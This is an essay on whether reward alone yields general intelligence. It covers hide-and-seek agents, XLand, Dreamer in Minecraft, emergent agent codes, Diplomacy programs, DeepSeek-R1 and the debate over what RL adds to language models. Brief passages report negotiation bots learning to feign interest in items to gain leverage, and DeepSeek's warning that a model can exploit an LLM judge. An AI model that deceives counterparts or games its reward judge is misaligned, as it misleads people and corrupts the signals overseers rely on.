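Nothing in the reward refers to boxes or ramps. The hiders needed shelter because of the seekers, and OpenAI's designers made it unusually easy to build. One action locks a box in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. When the designers gave each agent its own lock instead of one for the team, learning took far more games. They also let the part of the program that predicts future reward see the whole room during training. When they restricted it to what the agents could see, agents trained with the same computing power never progressed beyond strategies involving ramps.

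The fifth strategy depends on a flaw in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so it can stand on a box, hold on and make the box slide along with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the defence against ramps to be the last strategy, so this one surprised them. They also saw hiders flee the play area behind boxes. These tricks show that agents can discover skills nobody planned, and that a skill can depend closely on one particular world, since riding a box this way is impossible under ordinary physics.

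### Changing the world and changing the reward

Baker and colleagues repeated the training in simpler rooms with the same reward:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
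| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Random walls made the biggest difference. Even one hider and one seeker went through all six strategies when the walls were random, but without random walls, hiders in the one-against-one games mostly ran away and carried boxes as shields. These results are the clearest evidence in the experiments that agents learn more skills from the same reward in a richer world.

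The researchers also changed the reward, which tests the claim that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. In one game, being seen no longer mattered, and seekers earned 3 for each food pellet they collected while hiders lost 3. The hiders had time to prepare, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a wall around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner while a third followed at a distance, and the three shut the seekers in with boxes. Adding a small penalty for hiders who went too near the walls changed the time needed to learn this strategy by up to a factor of four, depending on when the penalty applied, but the strategy stayed nearly the same. So two different rewards produced building and teamwork, as Silver and colleagues would expect, though both rewards came from a contest between two teams.

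In another game, the hiders could also eat food while hidden, and each time they ate it, more appeared somewhere else in a central square. The best plan was to build a shelter that covered the whole square. The hiders learned this when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the room's. When the sides were a quarter as long, they built a small shelter for themselves and ignored the food, though it still offered extra reward. Either eight boxes could no longer cover the area, or the agents settled for less reward than they could have had. The learning conjecture requires that agents avoid the second kind of failure.

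A reward for curiosity gave less consistent results. Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When a situation was defined only by where the boxes were on the floor, the agents learned to get around and kept moving boxes. When the definition also included each box's rotation and speed, the agents moved the boxes much less, probably because a slight turn of a box now counted as new. The researchers had to choose by hand which kinds of novelty to reward, whereas the hide-and-seek reward needed no such choice. The bird that looked for worms did far better with a reward for novelty, but its designers had also specified what counted as new.

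### Skills that did not travel

If reward in a rich world produces general abilities, an agent should be able to use them outside the game it trained in. Baker and colleagues set five tests with the same kinds of boxes and controls as hide-and-seek. They compared agents that had played the game with agents trained on curiosity and agents with no earlier training. All three groups could learn from the tests.

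- Counting boxes that had slid out of sight behind a wall. The curiosity-trained agents did slightly better than the hide-and-seek agents.
- Finding a box, locking it and returning to the start. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both other groups.
- Locking four boxes in an order that the agent had to discover. The hide-and-seek agents again did slightly better.
- Moving boxes onto marked sites. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better here too.
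- Building a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents ended up no better than agents that started from nothing, and learned slightly more slowly.

Although the hide-and-seek agents from later stages of training had built shelters in millions of games, they did only about as well on the building tests as agents from the earliest stage, before any had used a box as a tool. Memory improved more steadily, and agents from the sixth stage scored 20% higher than agents from the first on the task of locking a box and returning.

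Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for later training to easily separate out the useful part. This complicates the argument in *Reward is enough* that abilities developed for one goal have the advantage of already being integrated with one another. Integration can also tie an ability to its goal, so that an agent can build a shelter only when someone is chasing it.

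Varying the goals is one way to avoid this. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated world from DeepMind in which the landscape, the goals and the other players all varied. A goal combined simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent could see its goal and earned 1 at every step while the goal was met. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks didn't succeed, so the researchers built a system that kept changing the mixture as the agent improved. The resulting agent earned some reward on every test level that people could solve, and performed well at versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never practised. It often experimented until it reached a state that satisfied its goal. This is the broadest competence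 in any of these experiments, but it came from varying the rewards as well as the world. Stooke and colleagues say they aimed for improvement from one generation of agents to the next "rather than seeking to maximise a singular objective". One could call "satisfy whatever goal you are shown" a single reward, but it comes much closer to rewarding general ability than a reward for pebbles does.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

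Minecraft's world is far larger than these rooms. The game generates an endless landscape of blocks, which players can break, collect and combine into tools using more than 350 recipes. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, and an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to get one. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, and believe it was the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch, without human demonstrations or a hand-made sequence of lessons.

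Dreamer does most of its learning inside its own model of the game:

1. The agent plays, and stores what it sees, does and earns.
2. A network called the world model compresses each moment into a short code. It learns to predict the next code from the agent's action, along with the reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to redraw the picture from the code, so the code has to keep track of what is on the screen.
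3. Starting from stored moments, a second network, the actor, chooses actions and continues the game for 15 steps inside the model.
4. A third network, the critic, estimates the return from each imagined moment. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

Fifteen steps last less than a second, since the agent acts 20 times a second. The critic has to account for everything after that. The return it learns to predict is

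Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where rₜ is the predicted reward, cₜ is the model's prediction of whether the game continues, vₜ is the critic's own estimate and λ is 0.95. At the last imagined step, the return is simply the critic's estimate. News of a distant reward therefore travels backwards through the critic's estimates over many rounds, much as the monkey's juice gave value first to the tone and then to the light.

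The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only 5% of its value. If the diamond were the only reward, it would count for less than 10⁻³¹ of its value to an agent 20 minutes away, and less than a thousandth even to an agent two minutes away.

But Dreamer also earned rewards on the way to the diamond. It got 1 the first time in each game that it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health it lost, and gained 0.01 for each it recovered. Hafner and colleagues call these rewards sparse, which is fair compared with many video games. But the list contains human knowledge about Minecraft, because somebody who knew the game wrote down the steps from a log to a diamond. The agent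 still had to work out a lot, including where to find each item and how many to collect. For example, a furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone, and only the first earns a reward.

Hafner and colleagues also used an easier version of the game:

- Blocks break within a few steps. In the ordinary game, a player may have to hold down the mouse button for hundreds of steps. An agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do this for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. If a block breaks after four steps, the chance is about one in 390,000.
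- The agent crafts a tool with a single action instead of moving items around a menu with the mouse.
- Jumping takes one action that also moves the agent forward, and the program holds the key down long enough for the game to register it.
- The game continues after the agent breaks diamond ore, so it has time to pick up the diamond. The version they started from could end too soon.

Hafner and colleagues argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. That is reasonable, and the easier game was still very hard for the other algorithms they tried. But the original game is just as rich, and a learner that begins with random actions would never break its first log there, because the chance of doing so is 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

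In all ten training runs, Dreamer found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Each run took nine days on a single graphics chip, with 64 copies of the game running at once. Scientific American (2025) also reports that Dreamer needs nine days to find a diamond, while an expert needs 20 to 30 minutes. An earlier system trained on 720 chips for nine days and also used recordings of human play, though, unlike Dreamer, it had to craft with the mouse and break blocks at normal speed.

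Dreamer found diamonds in Minecraft, but not reliably. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023 preprint) reports that by the end of training it got a diamond in 0.4% of games. Its average return was 9.1, so it typically reached about nine of the twelve milestones. The best of three other algorithms averaged 7.1, and none of the three ever found a diamond. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that Dreamer succeeds only occasionally because its model may not remember events for long enough.

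In an experiment that tested the contribution of reward more directly, the 2025 paper by Hafner and colleagues stopped one source of learning at a time from shaping the agent's internal representations on 14 tasks. Dreamer relied mainly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and much less on learning to predict reward. Its perception therefore came largely from a signal that its designers chose and that was unrelated to the task. Silver and colleagues allow such signals when they help an agent earn reward, and this one clearly helped. But Byrnes's argument that perception needs its own training fits Dreamer better than the idea that an agent learns to see because seeing helps it earn reward.

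Hafner and colleagues used one algorithm with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, which is impressive. As with AlphaZero, though, only the algorithm is general, since the researchers trained a new agent for each task. They mention a single model that learns across many worlds as a future goal.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds purely from recorded data, without practising in the real game. The motivation was robotics, where a partly trained agent can do damage. Dreamer 4 sees only the screen, uses an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and crafts through the game's own menus, so it lacks several of DreamerV3's shortcuts. Its world model learns mostly from unlabelled video, plus a small amount labelled with the players' actions, and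 the agent then learns from reward inside the world that this model generates. This is a form of pretraining, since the agent starts with a detailed model of how Minecraft looks and responds. The designers also divided the job into 20 tasks, and a fixed series of prompts leads the agent through them to the diamond.

### Where the designers helped

In all these experiments, the designers helped most where an agent would otherwise have had no feedback. Heess and colleagues included low hurdles because an agent wouldn't clear a tall one by accident. OpenAI let hiders lock objects in place, so even a clumsy hider could build a shelter that stayed up. Dreamer was rewarded for milestones it could reach long before the diamond, and blocks that broke faster let it get its first log. These are all solutions to the berry problem. The experiments therefore support the claim that a simple reward can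 produce complicated skills in a rich world, but they give much less support to the learning conjecture, according to which this should happen without help from someone who knows the task.

The designers didn't plan every step, as the seekers trapped in the corner show, but they included the lock and the milestones because they knew what they wanted the agents to learn. Nature also supplies easy versions of hard problems, such as low branches for a young squirrel to practise on, though only by chance. It is therefore hard to tell from these results how much an agent would learn in a world that nobody had arranged for it.

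None of the agents learned a language. The hiders could signal to each other only by moving, and the XLand agents received their goals in a fixed code that they never had to use themselves. The agents also didn't have to manage a long life. A game of hide-and-seek lasted 240 steps, an XLand task two minutes and a Minecraft game at most an hour. Everything then started again, so no agent had to remember anything from one game to the next, whereas a squirrel that forgets where it buried its nuts goes hungry in winter.

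Even in Minecraft, the agents used only a small part of the world. They could have built farms and houses. The computer scientist Jeff Clune told Scientific American that a bigger target for AI is to kill the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature. A diamond collector might also have benefited from trading with other players or persuading them to dig. Silver and colleagues imagine their pebble collector learning to deal with people in this way, but Dreamer played alone.

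## Language models, which learn from human text before reward

None of the agents in the simulated worlds learned to talk. Language models, which can talk, are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They learn this before receiving any reward, which makes them an awkward case for the hypothesis that language comes from pursuing reward.

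### Language in the 2021 paper

Silver and colleagues treat the sentences an agent hears as observations and the sentences it utters as actions, and they argue that it learns to use both because they bring reward. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog can get a stick without walking to it. To eat, a person may have to follow complicated directions, explain how to grow a crop, or keep up friendships that make bargaining easier.

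Language models were already doing well in 2021. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that predicting text may not be enough for language "in its full richness". They give four reasons:

- People combine language with what they see and do. Two people carrying an awkward object talk, gesture and watch each other's faces.
- People use language to get results. A salesperson learns which words sell, and a politician learns which words win votes.
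- The value of talking depends on the speaker's situation. A miner needs to discuss the stability of rocks and a farmer the fertility of soil, and both lose working time while they talk.
- A rich world produces situations that no collection of text covers, such as a new disease or a rival's new grievance. People then have to find out by experience what to say.

The point about results has held up well, because developers now routinely use reward after pretraining to make a model's replies more useful. The other points depend on what the text leaves out, and a large enough collection leaves out less than one might expect, since it includes books by people in jobs as different as mining and farming.

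Silver and colleagues are firmer about human data in general. They argue that an agent learning from a fixed set of recordings can solve only problems that are already largely solved in them. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its beliefs, fill the most important gaps in its knowledge, and find better behaviour than any in the record. They conclude that imitating people can't be enough for an intelligence that has to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments.

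The nut harvester is a good example against learning by copying squirrels, but a weaker one against learning from human text, which describes engines, steel, orchards and earlier harvesters. Someone who had only read about these things might combine them into a new design, though they would probably have to build the machine to find out whether it worked.

### Skinner and Chomsky on learning to talk

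Silver and colleagues trace their view of language to behaviourism, and cite Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957). Skinner thought that people learn to speak much as a rat learns to press a lever, by repeating whatever has had good consequences. A thirsty child who says "milk" and gets milk is more likely to say it next time. Skinner called a request like this a mand, and he called naming something a tact, as when a child says "dog" in front of a dog and a parent smiles.

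Roitblat borrowed the painting example from Chomsky's 1959 review of the book. Chomsky argued that "reinforcement" has an exact meaning for a rat in a box, where it is a food pellet, but that Skinner stretched the word to cover almost anything, including a writer's prospect of being read centuries later. He also denied that parents teach language by carefully rewarding their children. Children pick up much of it from television or from other children in the street, and they soon understand sentences that nobody has said before. He concluded that they must have an inborn ability to work out the rules of a language from what they hear.

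Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested part of this in 1970, using recordings of young children talking with their mothers. The mothers' approval depended mostly on whether a sentence was true rather than whether it was grammatical. One mother agreed when her daughter told her, in broken grammar, that she was a girl.

Silver and colleagues' agents differ from Skinner's rats in having an internal state. This helps to explain new sentences, since an agent with a memory can combine words it learned separately, but it doesn't explain where the feedback comes from. A child who says "want milk" gets the same milk as one who says "I would like some milk, please", so a reward for milk gives little reason to learn the grammar. Better grammar might help the child years later, when bargaining or courting, but early experience wouldn't reveal that gain, just as it didn't reveal the berry forager's distant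 gain.

The inborn language ability that Chomsky proposed could, like the gazelle's running, be a product of reproductive success, so his objection applies only to the idea that a child's own rewards are enough for language.

### Codes that agents invent

Researchers have tried to get language to emerge from reward alone by giving agents a way to send signals and a reason to cooperate. The usual experiment is a guessing game. One agent sees an object, sends symbols that have no meaning at first, and earns a reward if a second agent acts correctly on them.

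Satwik Kottur, José Moura and colleagues ran a version with two-way conversation in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). Their objects came in four shapes, four colours and four styles, 64 in all. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes by exchanging symbols. When the agents had plenty of symbols, the one that saw the object gave each object its own symbol and ignored the questions. This earned the full reward in training, but the agents did badly with objects they hadn't seen before. Twelve words, one for each shape, colour and style, would have described all 64 objects, including the new ones. The agents came close to such a code only after the researchers cut the number of symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between questions.

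Invented codes also differ from human languages in the length of their messages. People use short words for common things, but Rahma Chaabouni, Eugene Kharitonov and colleagues found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) that their agents sent the longest messages for the most common inputs. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the agents were not penalized for length, whereas speaking tires people.

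These games are simple environments by the standards of *Reward is enough*, so their failure to produce human language doesn't refute the hypothesis. They do show how closely the agents' codes fit the pressures that the designers included. A reward for guessing objects would not lead agents to English in particular, because English is a convention among people and the games had no human players.

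In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained programs on human conversations about how to divide books, hats and balls, and then rewarded them for good deals. When both sides kept learning from reward, their sentences drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one side fixed. The programs also learned to feign interest in an item they didn't want so that they could concede it later. Nobody had taught them to do this, which supports the view that reward can teach a speaker to use language for a purpose, although these programs had already learned the language from human conversations.

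### Diplomacy and human conventions

The board game Diplomacy shows the value of human data even when the players don't talk to each other. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War, and they all move their armies at the same time. No power can get far alone, so players have to form alliances and guess when an ally will betray them.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues at Facebook trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, without human games. In no-press Diplomacy, players communicate only through their moves. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it did poorly alone against six programs that had started from human games, and one of those programs also did poorly against six copies of DORA. The two kinds of program had learned different ways of cooperating.

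The letter robot could have the same problem. If it trained in a building full of copies of itself, it might learn that everyone passes on the left, and then collide with clerks who pass on the right. Both habits are equally good, so self-play wouldn't reveal which one the clerks use. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because a player with an unbeatable strategy does well against any opponent and needs nobody's cooperation.

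The next program, Diplodocus, kept close to human habits as it learned. Its basic rule chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where h(a) is the probability that a human player would choose a, Q(a) is the result the program expects from it, and λ sets how much weight human habits get. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and the program expects results of 0.2 and 0.3. With λ = 0.1, it makes the usual move about 77% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it almost always makes the unusual one. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues reported a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone who played more than two games.

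Meta, formerly Facebook, then built Cicero to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. Cicero combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on internet text and messages from human games. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent rewarded only for winning would have learned human conventions if it had played against people from the start. That is probably true, but the agent would have needed millions of games with them. Recorded games are a practical substitute for an environment full of people, and text may serve the same purpose in learning language.

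### A reward for right answers

The most successful approach so far has been pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested a particularly simple version, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from predicting text to learning from reward, without the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate answers that people have written or chosen.

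The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A child who hears 30,000 words a day would need about a million years to hear that much, so Chomsky was right that children do something remarkable with very little language. Before any training with reward, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

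Training then repeated the following steps 10,400 times:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic. A fixed instruction told it to set out its reasoning before its answer.
2. A program checked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did following the required layout. Nobody scored the reasoning itself.
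3. The program compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question, using A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r), where r is the reward.
4. Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, while limiting how far the model could change at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the layout. Counting only the reward for correctness, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about the question.

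Pretraining makes correct answers frequent enough for reward to reinforce them. If a pretrained model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 answers will be correct about 93% of the time. A network with random settings would produce random tokens. If a correct answer required five particular tokens and each could be any of 100,000, the network's chance of success would be one in 10²⁵. Like the Minecraft player who can never break a first log, it would practically never earn a reward, so no amount of reward for correct answers would help it.

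By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, and 86.7% when DeepSeek combined 16 answers to each. Its answers became steadily longer, and its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training. It also began to check its results, go back over its steps and try other methods, though these habits were not rewarded directly. At one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered something. In one example, it stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again.

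AlphaZero similarly learned to protect its king because doing so helped it win. But R1-Zero may not have invented its habits. DeepSeek reports that its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says the base model had therefore seen a lot of written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could pick out the best of what the model could already produce.

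The reward also had a narrow effect. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one line of reasoning, and it was poor at following instructions. For its general assistant, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added about 800,000 worked examples and further rewards, including one for replies that another language model, acting as a judge, would prefer. AlpacaEval tests how good a model's replies seem next to another model's. DeepSeek-R1's win rate on it rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage of training, which used these rewards. Silver and colleagues would expect language to improve when it has consequences. DeepSeek warns, though, that a model can learn to exploit a judge of this kind, and that tasks such as writing still lack a reliable checker.

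### New ability or better aim

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using the ones it has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by letting them try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

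When a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, the number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and after training it solves one in 80% of attempts and the other never. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% on average and the trained model 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model scores more than 90% and the trained model 50%.

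Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As training went on, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

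A base model might have guessed some answers correctly, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a school-level set, at least one solution was valid. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' answers, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model however many attempts each had.

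In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Akgül, Kannan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning affects the choice of token at only 1–3% of positions, and that the token it promotes is always among the base model's five most likely. They matched the results of reinforcement learning without using it, by adjusting the model only where it was most uncertain.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took a base model and its trained version and had the base model write the answers. Wherever the two models' favourite next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, it had the following effect:

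| How the model wrote its answers | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, always starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always began its responses with "Alright", and starting the base model's responses with that word produced about a third of the gain. The mixed method recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. With 256 attempts, it also solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

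The trained model chose only about 4% of the tokens in the mixed answers, but that share doesn't measure how much it learned from reward. The answers were about 6,200 tokens long, so it chose around 250 tokens in each. A beginner at chess who could ask a grandmaster about one move in 25 would play far better, but that wouldn't mean the grandmaster knew only slightly more than the beginner. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gain was much smaller when the base model used its own most likely token at those positions, so the trained model's choices mattered.

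Other findings suggest that the reward sometimes matters little. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes how training with random rewards had improved reasoning, but only in the Qwen family of models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers suspect that a model's most common answers receive the most random rewards because they come up most often, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which improves the model if its usual method is good.

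On the other side, surveys such as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cite evidence that long enough training on unfamiliar tasks can produce strategies the base model lacks. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had. In experiments reported in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts solved all 29 of the school-level problems that reinforcement learning had apparently taught it to solve, but longer training could add modest improvements in reasoning.

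Part of the dispute is about what it means to have an ability. A student who solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, would not pass an exam. The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns behaviour, and a model that is right four times in five behaves very differently from one that is right one time in six. A program that plays chess at random has a tiny chance of playing any game that AlphaZero has played, but that doesn't mean AlphaZero learned nothing. Yue and colleagues concede that random text would eventually contain every correct solution, but they point out that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts.

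The important difference is how often each system could perform well before it was trained with reward. AlphaZero started with practically no chance of playing at the level that later became normal for it. In most of the language experiments, the model already succeeded occasionally because it had been trained to predict human text, and reward made those successes frequent.

### Sutton's case against language models

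In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models start in the wrong place, although he might have welcomed R1-Zero as a success for reward. Patel published the interview as *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton's main complaint is that language models have no goal. Predicting text doesn't change what comes next, so he doesn't count it as a goal. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and that a model therefore can't have knowledge, because knowledge can be checked. He also doesn't accept that the models understand the world. He says they "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but can't predict what will happen, and that they don't learn from unexpected events in a conversation.

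Patel answers that copying people gives a model a reasonable starting point. The model will then get some answers right, and can learn from experience which ones. R1-Zero was trained in much this way. Patel also points out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that such a model does seem to have the goal of solving the problems.

Sutton partly concedes the point. He says that mathematics is a matter of computation and that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but that an agent has to learn about the physical world from what happens there. His objection about goals therefore applies to pretraining but not to a model later trained with reward. R1-Zero's training adjusted it according to whether its answers were right. His objection that a model stops learning is stronger, since R1-Zero's parameters stop changing when training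 ends. Patel replies that a model can notice a mistake and change its approach while it works on a problem. But that improvement doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless someone trains the model again.

Sutton also expects a pattern in the history of AI to repeat. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods which rely on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to general methods that use more computation. He thinks researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and switch to experience later, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", because they become attached to the human knowledge. The change from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero is his best example. Diplomacy is a good counterexample, because programs that learned from human games got on better with human players. Language is probably more like Go when the task is to write a proof,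 whose correctness doesn't depend on human habits, and more like Diplomacy in conversation, where both partners need to use words in the same way.

Patel and Sutton also disagree about children. Patel thinks they learn a lot by imitation. Sutton replies that there is no basic animal learning process called imitation, and that an infant waving its arms has no example to copy. This seems to depart from the 2021 paper he co-wrote, which calls imitation an important ability in people and animals. These positions can fit together, because a baby sees its mother pick up a spoon but never sees the signals her brain sends to her muscles, so it has to find the right signals by trial and error. A language model, by contrast, gets the exact token that a human writer chose.

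Patel then borrows an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, and no one person could work them all out. People learn them by watching their elders and add small improvements. Sutton accepts this, but calls it a small thing on top of trial and error and prediction. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on the surface.

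If so, language models have the layer without the abilities a squirrel has. Patel notes that this is odd, because every mammal keeps learning throughout its life and almost none can do mathematics, while the models can do mathematics but don't keep learning. This counts against the account in *Reward is enough*, where language develops in an agent that already perceives, moves and pursues food. But it doesn't show that the models' way of acquiring language is a dead end.

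The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver also thinks human knowledge limits language models. He has argued this in an essay with Sutton and founded a company to pursue the alternative.

### Inborn knowledge or prediction

Defenders of the hypothesis can account for language models by treating what they learn in pretraining as inborn knowledge supplied by design, which the 2021 paper allows. R1-Zero, for example, could already read when its reinforcement learning began, much as a gazelle is born ready to run.

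The amount of information in a pretrained model is a problem for this reading. Even at one byte each, DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters hold about 5.4 trillion bits, 900 times as much as the human genome. A baby is born able to learn any language but has yet to learn one, while the base model could already produce text in its languages before reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues also expect agents in richer environments to depend more on learning and less on innate knowledge, whereas developers have pretrained language models on as much text as they could find.

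The alternative is that the model learned most of its abilities by predicting text, and reward only directed how it used them. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training. Even if every answer had been the maximum length DeepSeek ever allowed, they would total 0.35 trillion tokens, about 2% of the base model's training text. Each answer was marked right or wrong, so the reward for correctness gave at most one bit per answer, or about 5 million bits in all. That is far too little to teach a language, but possibly enough to teach a model which of its habits to rely on.

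For language, this second account fits the evidence better. The base model could write grammatical English and Chinese before it had earned any reward, while agents trained only on reward invented codes that no person would use. Prediction alone did much worse at reliable reasoning. The base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems, and training with reward raised that to 77.9%. This is good evidence for Silver and colleagues' claim that prediction alone can't be enough because it doesn't tell an agent which action to choose. That claim is much smaller than the claim that reward is enough for language.

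Defenders of the hypothesis could still argue that reward produced language indirectly. The people who wrote the text had learned to talk in a rich world, and if their ancestors first spoke because speaking brought food and allies, a language model has copied something that reward created. We can't test this by studying language models, because they would copy the text equally well wherever human language had come from.

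## Results that would confirm or refute the hypothesis, and the company testing it

None of the systems described so far gained broad abilities from one ordinary reward without help from human text or designers who arranged the steps. Silver and Sutton, two of the four people who proposed the hypothesis, now want to build one that does. They published their reasoning in 2025, and Silver has since founded a company to act on it.

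### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide the recent history of AI into periods. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero learned from their own experience, but only on closed problems with an exact reward. In the era of human data, language models could do many more kinds of task, but Silver and Sutton think the field gave up the ability of programs to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect a coming era of experience to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. In their view, agents will act in the world for months or years, and the data they generate will eventually far exceed what people have written.

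Their example of the change is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to be grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of an agent's actions. Language models often learn instead from a person who rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might read a cake recipe and mark it down for containing beetroot, whereas a grounded reward would come from the people who ate the cake. An agent that learns from the expert can never discover a recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. Other grounded signals include exam results, profits, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton repeat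 the 2021 claim more cautiously, saying that even one such signal, pursued effectively enough, "may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence".

They also concede that an agent pursuing a single fixed signal doesn't look like a useful assistant, because different users want different things. They propose a neural network that works out the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For one who wants to learn Spanish, it might be exam results. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, so learning happens at two levels, with satisfaction as the top-level goal and signals from the world as the lower-level one.

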